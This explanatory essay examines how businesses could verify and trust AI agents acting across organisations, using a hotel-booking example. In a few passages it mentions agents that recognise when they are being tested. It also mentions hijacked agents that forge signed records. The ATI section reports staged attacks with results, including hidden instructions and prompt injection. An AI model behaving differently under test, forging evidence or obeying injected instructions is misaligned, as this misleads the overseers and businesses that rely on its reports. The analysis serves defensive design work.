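Retesting can't deal with harm that no single agent causes. Suppose forty AI travel agents each hold three rooms at a 120-room hotel for ten minutes while their customers decide, and each is within its limit. The hotel now seems full, so its pricing agent, which also follows its rules, raises the price from 170 to 250 euros a night. The customers see the new price and drop out, the holds expire, and the hotel has 120 empty rooms. This could happen even if every agent had a valid certificate and a log with no violations.

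A tester would have to run many agents together to find this problem, and guess which ones will meet. AIUC recommends testing interactions between agents. It also wants financial authorities to track how many institutions depend on the same model or platform, because agents that share one may all make the same mistake at once. AIUC says that relying on a few certifiers or test methods can also produce shared false confidence. The hotel could solve its own problem more simply by limiting the total number of rooms on hold or charging a small fee for each hold.

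### What liability and insurance add

Tests won't prevent all harm, so it matters who pays for it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to proposals to let private organisations certify the developers of the most advanced AI, because developers would choose their own auditors. It argues instead for compulsory liability insurance, since insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. The same argument applies to companies that run agents.

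Insurance could also correct for a misleading test. If the agent that seems to fail 1% of the time really fails 10%, and each failure costs a hotel 340 euros, an insurer that believed the test would expect to pay 3.40 euros per booking but would actually pay 34. After a few hundred bookings it would notice, and would raise the premium or cancel the policy. Claims come from real bookings, so an agent can't reduce them by recognising when it is being tested. Some insurers already want evidence before they sell a policy. According to the Box Commons, Armilla AI requires independent verification of a model's performance, bias and behaviour.

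This works only for losses that somebody can prove and trace to the agent. The five hotels whose rooms the travel agent cancelled at the last minute have no claim, because the agent kept to their terms. A customer who never learns that her agent overpaid by 55 euros won't claim either. A company with full cover may also take less care, so insurers usually make the policyholder pay part of each loss.

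Insurers also depend on losses being mostly unrelated. They can spread the cost of one agent's wrong dates over thousands of customers, but a faulty update to a popular model could make thousands of agents misbehave at once. An insurer can exclude such events or limit how many agents running on the same model it covers. The hotel would then have to check whether the travel agent's policy covered the kind of failure most likely to affect all its bookings together.

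## Recognising issuers across organisations and borders

Suppose the travel agent presents a credential in which the Nordic Travel Guild vouches that a licensed company runs the agent. The hotel's software looks up the guild's public key and finds the signature valid. But the hotel has never heard of the guild, and can't tell from the signature whether it is a real association or one the travel company made up.

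If a second issuer signs a credential to vouch for the guild, the hotel needs a reason to trust that issuer too. The chain of credentials has to end with an issuer whose key the hotel accepts without further proof. Engineers call such a key a trust anchor. The hotel can take its trust anchors from an official list, agree on them with partner organisations, or choose them itself.

### Lists, agreements and the hotel's own policy

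The EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identities and signatures, relies on official lists. After an issuer passes an audit, a national supervisor decides whether to grant it "qualified" status, and the issuer must pass another audit at least every two years to keep it. Each member state publishes a signed list of its qualified issuers, and the European Commission publishes a list of those lists. To check a Swedish issuer, software in Portugal starts with the Commission's list, follows it to Sweden's, and looks up the issuer's key and its status on the day of the signature. Portugal must recognise a qualified signature from Sweden. If a qualified issuer causes damage, the law presumes it was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

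The travel company could use a qualified seal, an organisation's equivalent of a signature, to confirm that a certain key belongs to its agent. The hotel would then know which legal entity to complain to. But a supervisor that approves an issuer of seals doesn't examine tests of how well agents handle bookings. An issuer that is excellent at checking company registers may know nothing about cancellation policies, so a list of approved issuers is useful only if it shows what each one is approved for.

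An approved issuer can also fail. In 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer that browsers accepted, and created a false certificate for Google, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of accepted issuers, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

Organisations can agree to accept each other's issuers. A researcher who visits another university can often use its wifi with her own university's account, because both universities belong to eduroam. Agreements between pairs of organisations work for a few regular partners but not for a whole market. If 1,000 travel companies each had to make an agreement with 1,000 hotels, they would need a million agreements. A federation avoids this by having every member accept one set of rules, though somebody has to decide who may join.

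The hotel can also set its own policy. It might accept any issuer for one refundable room that the guest pays for in advance, but require a qualified seal for a group booking. This is flexible, but every hotel has to do its own research, and a busy owner will probably accept only issuers she already knows. Even a hotel that uses an official list needs some policy, because the list doesn't show whether an issuer is reliable enough for a booking of two hundred rooms.

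### Which claims need outside evidence

Some claims don't need a recognised issuer at all. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, propose a test for finding the ones that need evidence an outsider can verify. A claim is in this group if it meets three conditions:

1. Whether it is valid depends on evidence or authority that more than one organisation controls.
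2. Somebody has to act on it without letting the party that makes the claim control all the evidence for it.
3. People must still be able to check or dispute it after something has gone wrong, such as a revocation, an outage or a conflict between two sets of records.

Li and Xia apply the test to four examples from business computing. Similar claims about Alice's booking would come out like this:

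| Claim | Who relies on it | Outside evidence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice authorised this booking | The hotel | Yes | Her permission comes from outside the hotel, and she may have withdrawn it |
| The travel company's rules allowed its agent to search for hotels | The travel company | No | One company controls the rules, the decision and the log |
| The log extract that the company gave an auditor is a fair record | The auditor | It depends | The answer varies with the purpose of the audit and the assurance the auditor accepts |
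| The company has shut out a hijacked agent and cancelled its bookings | The hotel | Yes | The two sides' logs may conflict |

The test is useful because it applies to a particular claim rather than a whole technology. The travel company can keep its search rules in any format, but it needs to express Alice's permission in a form the hotel can check.

A recognised signature doesn't make the evidence true. Li and Xia warn of "evidence laundering", in which a hijacked agent invents a record and signs it in the correct format. They recommend a further safeguard, such as the other party's records, a way to challenge the claim, or a report from an assessor who states what it examined. They also say a verifier should check whether a permission was valid when the agent acted. If the agent makes a booking on Tuesday and Alice withdraws her permission on Wednesday, a verifier checking on Thursday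 shouldn't conclude that the booking was unauthorised.

Li and Xia, who work for a China Mobile company, did not build a prototype, and nobody classified the examples independently. The test does not require a central service. It identifies where organisations need shared formats and rules for disputes, but not which issuers the hotel should accept.

### One request under the King, Ramdhany and Liu proposal

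*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) describes how two trust domains could handle such a request. Each domain sets its own trust anchors and decides which credentials to accept, how to revoke them, and what records to keep. A gateway, a program at the domain's boundary, checks requests entering or leaving the domain.

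If the travel company and the hotel's software company both followed the proposal, Alice's booking could go as follows:

1. The travel agent receives Alice's task and gets a token from the travel company that covers only that task.
2. It gives the token to the company's gateway and states what it wants to do.
3. The gateway asks to exchange the token for one that the hotel's domain accepts. If the hotel's domain trusts the travel company, it issues a token that expires within minutes or hours. The token is limited to this purpose and to a certain number of further delegations.
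4. The two sides authenticate each other. The travel agent then sends its request with the new token and a record of everyone in the chain, starting with Alice.
5. The hotel's agent checks the token, the chain and its own policy. The gateway and the hotel also check that nobody has revoked the credentials.
6. Both domains log the request under the same reference, so an auditor can match their records.

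The exchange in step 3 uses an existing extension of OAuth. With it, the hotel's agent has to process only its own domain's tokens, however many partners the hotel has. The chain of identities in step 4 lets the hotel apply different rules to Alice and to the software acting for her.

Step 3 also leaves the hotel with its original problem, because the hotel's domain will exchange the token only if it already trusts the travel company, for example through trust anchors that somebody set up in advance. King and colleagues explain how to use existing trust but not how a hotel should decide whether to trust a stranger. They also leave out global naming and discovery, and they list the safety of the agent's behaviour as a non-goal.

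They let each domain decide what to do when it can't check for revocations. A domain with high security needs might reject the request, while one with less at stake might accept it, log the missed check and run it later. Accepting it seems reasonable for a refundable room but not for an expensive booking, because a thief could block the revocation service to get a request accepted unchecked, much as an attacker could block the ANS log.

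This proposal is an Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and the IETF lists this one as an individual submission, not the product of a working group. The March version was valid only until 16 September 2026. King and colleagues report no implementation or measurements, and they leave several details to a later version, including exactly how to represent a chain of delegation.

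### The same request under Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, a proposal from two researchers at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, comes with software and an experiment. Each organisation runs its own certificate issuer, and no authority stands above them. Before the first request, the travel company and the hotel's software company exchange their issuers' public keys. The booking request then goes through these checks:

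1. The travel agent signs its request and attaches a certificate from the travel company's issuer.
2. The hotel's checking software, which runs outside the language model, confirms that the signature matches the agent's identifier. The identifier is a hash of the agent's public key, so another agent can't simply adopt it.
3. The software checks that the certificate is for this identifier, comes from an accepted issuer and hasn't expired, and that the hotel's side hasn't cut off the travel company. The issuer may vouch only for its own organisation, so the travel company can't certify an agent as belonging to an airline.
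4. The software confirms that the hotel's own agent is running its approved model, tools and system prompt.
5. While the hotel's agent works, the software checks every database read and write. A request from another organisation may read records but not change them.
6. The software records each allowed action in a signed log.

Step 5 would block Alice's booking, because reserving a room changes the hotel's records. The researchers modelled their organisations on universities, where it makes sense that one can't order another to mark a student as graduated. A hotel would need a narrower rule that lets an outside agent add a reservation but not change anyone else's.

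The researchers simulated eight organisations whose agents used six different toolkits, and staged 14 attacks involving two of the organisations. They ran each attack with five language models and five wordings, three times each, though they had to leave out a few failed runs. These are some of the results:

| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
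| A partner that the organisation has cut off sends hidden instructions | 37% | 100% |
| An issuer vouches for an organisation it doesn't own | 75% | 100% |
| Somebody swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Another organisation orders a change to records | 15% | 71% |
| Advising notes contain a prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

The checks took about 174 microseconds per request on a laptop, a tiny fraction of the time a language model needs to answer. They did not noticeably interfere with ordinary work, as the agents completed 91% of harmless tasks without the checks and 92% with them.

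The results at 100% are believable but unsurprising, since ordinary code that checks the date will reject an expired certificate every time. The overall figure of 84% depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose, because another certificate attack would have raised it and another prompt injection would have lowered it. For three of the attacks, they measured results only with no defence and with the relevant check on. The figure for the other eleven rose from 40% to 80%. A panel of five language models judged whether each attack had failed, and four of them were also among the agents under test.

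The more serious weakness is that all eight organisations ran inside one program. The simulation checked a sender's certificate when the request first entered the federation. When one organisation passed the request to another, it checked only whether the receiver had cut off the sender. The simulation therefore didn't fully test ATI's intended use, which is exchange between separate organisations.

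They have also released a software package that goes further than the simulation. It lets the travel company's issuer put the approved model and tools, and a hash of the prompt, into the agent's credential. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is currently running, which the hotel's software compares with the credential. This would catch an employee who changed the prompt without permission, but not a dishonest travel company, because the company controls the computer that produces the report. The measurements come from the simulation, not from this package.

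ATI limits the damage a bad issuer can do. A thief who takes over the travel company's issuer can create false travel agents but not false airline agents. But the hotel's side still needs a reason to exchange keys with the travel company. If the Nordic Travel Guild offered its key, none of the six steps would show whether to accept it. The researchers leave a standard way of finding a federation's members to future work.

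### What NIST is working on

The US standards agency NIST started with agents inside organisations. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercially available products, published a concept paper called *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed to focus on businesses and government agencies, where the organisation can see and control its agents. They suggested using agents to help staff with everyday work, analyse security data and develop software. The initial project would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, although a later stage might include agents that belong to individuals or deal with the public.

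That excludes Alice's booking, at least at first. It is a sensible place to start, because a company that can't tell its own agents apart won't be able to vouch for them to a hotel. The paper names existing standards for different parts of the job:

| Standard | What it could do for agents |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connect agents to tools and data |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Control what an agent may access |
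| OpenID Connect | Pass on information about who has logged in |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs cryptographic identities |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove agents' accounts across systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Apply detailed access rules that can change as events occur |

The paper also included hard questions for public comment, such as who decides whether a user may see the combination of two data sets that are each harmless alone and that the user's agent may read. NIST received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

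In a blog post based on the comments, NIST argued that identity systems have had many of the same problems as agents for decades. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), followed on 27 October and set out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, people should be involved in riskier actions, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of what it did. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try.

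These principles apply to consumers as well as businesses, and NIST plans demonstrations for both. That makes the project more relevant to Alice's case, though a consumer's agent that works only with companies she already uses would not have to deal with unknown issuers. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology can't satisfy every principle. The final product will be a practical guide, not a law or a register of approved issuers.

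The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page reports that the centre has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, but it describes even a draft project description as something to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.)

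### The ITU's distinction between identity and trustworthiness

On 9 July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, according to The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026). In the ITU's launch statement, co-chair Amir Banifatemi distinguishes identity (who is acting) from trustworthiness (what conduct to expect).

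The distinction matters when choosing issuers, because a business register can confirm that the travel company exists but not that its agent behaves well. The group's ITU home page says the main question is whether, and under what conditions, an agent should be trusted to act. A hotel could reasonably trust the travel agent to book one room for Alice but not to access its whole guest list.

The ITU's terms of reference include security, privacy, human oversight, and criteria and benchmarks for assessing trustworthiness. Good benchmarks would help, because a pass could then mean the same thing from issuers in different countries. But they would share the problems any certificate has with testing behaviour, such as agents recognising that they are being tested.

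Compare the Cloud's *UN standards body opens a working group* lists common terminology, reference designs, trust frameworks and a roadmap for standards among the group's planned results. The group reports to the ITU's security standards group, and its first meeting was scheduled for Paris in November 2026. It is a focus group, which gathers experts before a formal standard exists, so its results would be preparation for a standard.

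Even with a successful ITU standard, the hotel might still have to decide which issuers to trust. Agreeing on a certificate format is much easier than agreeing on issuers. The certificates that browsers check, like ATI's, follow an ITU standard called X.509. Anyone can read a certificate in that format, but browser makers still decide which issuers to accept.

### Central registration or federation

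A government could avoid much of this by requiring every agent to register with one authority. If the travel agent reserved 500 rooms and disappeared, each hotel would know to ask that authority about it. Checking applicants' legal identities would also make it harder for one person to pass as half a million independent participants, as happened on Moltbook.

A central register would also make revocation simpler. Suppose a thief steals the travel company's key at noon and the company notices at once. The register can mark the key as revoked, and every hotel that downloads the register hourly will reject the thief by about one o'clock. In ATI's federation, each organisation keeps its own revocation list. If the travel company has exchanged keys with 1,000 hotels, each hotel has to learn of the theft and revoke the key itself, and the thief can still use the key at any hotel that hasn't done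 so. A federation can share its revocations, but it then needs a common service that its members trust.

Central systems can also fail for everyone at once. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in a chip that Estonia used in its national identity cards. The government suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards until their holders updated them. This showed how quickly a central authority can act, but also how many people can depend on one component.

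A register could be used for surveillance. If hotels had to consult it before each booking, and every customer had her own registered agent, the authority could track Alice's trips. Letting hotels download the whole register would prevent this, as it does with status lists. Federations can also compromise privacy. King and colleagues allow gateways to decrypt and inspect agents' messages for security or legal compliance, if the authorities on both sides know and consent. A gateway that handles all of the travel company's requests could learn a lot about its customers.

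A government that controls the list of issuers may also misuse it. In 2023 hundreds of security researchers objected to a draft revision of eIDAS that would have required browsers to accept website certificates from any issuer on the national lists. They feared that a government could list an issuer willing to create false certificates, then use those certificates to read people's internet traffic. The final law still requires browsers to recognise these certificates, but lets browser makers take precautions when they have well-founded concerns about a security breach. A law on agents would need a similar exception, so that a hotel could reject credentials from an approved issuer that hackers had taken over.

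Registration can also shut out small developers. Suppose registering and auditing an agent costs 10,000 euros a year. That is one cent per booking for a company whose agent makes a million bookings a year, but 20 euros per booking for a developer whose agent makes 500. A federation of private agreements may be even harder to join, because a large hotel chain has little reason to pay a lawyer to negotiate with a two-person company and can turn it away without explanation. A public register with a low fee and published rules could be fairer, particularly if applicants could appeal.

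National systems may also fail to recognise each other. China has a national standard for connecting agents, and Estonia plans to introduce identities for them. A Chinese credential won't help Alice's travel agent in Lisbon unless the hotel accepts its issuer, even if the hotel's software can read it. An Estonian credential might have a similar problem, because under the EU's eIDAS regulation, member states recognise each other's electronic identities for people and organisations, but not for AI agents. An Estonian company could put a qualified seal on its agent's credential, and Portugal would recognise the seal. The hotel would then know that the company had made the claims in the credential, but not whether they were true.

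A mixed system seems better than either extreme. Public authorities already register companies, so they could also confirm which company holds which key. Each company could then issue credentials to its own agents. The authority wouldn't need to know about forty short-lived copies of the travel agent, and ATI's rule that an issuer may vouch only for its own organisation would stop the company from certifying anyone else's agents. Hotels could accept unregistered developers for small, prepaid bookings and require a registered company for larger ones.

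This arrangement works less well for individuals who run their own agents. Alice might build her own travel agent and have no company to register. Her bank or national identity service could confirm that a real person is responsible without telling the hotel her name, but it would need a procedure for revealing her name if the agent caused damage.

It would also leave open who approves the issuers of capability and behaviour credentials. A supervisor can use the business register to tell whether an issuer checked the travel company's registration number. But to tell whether an issuer's booking tests predict what an agent will do in Lisbon next month, the supervisor would need records of how agents performed after they were certified, including the bookings that went wrong.
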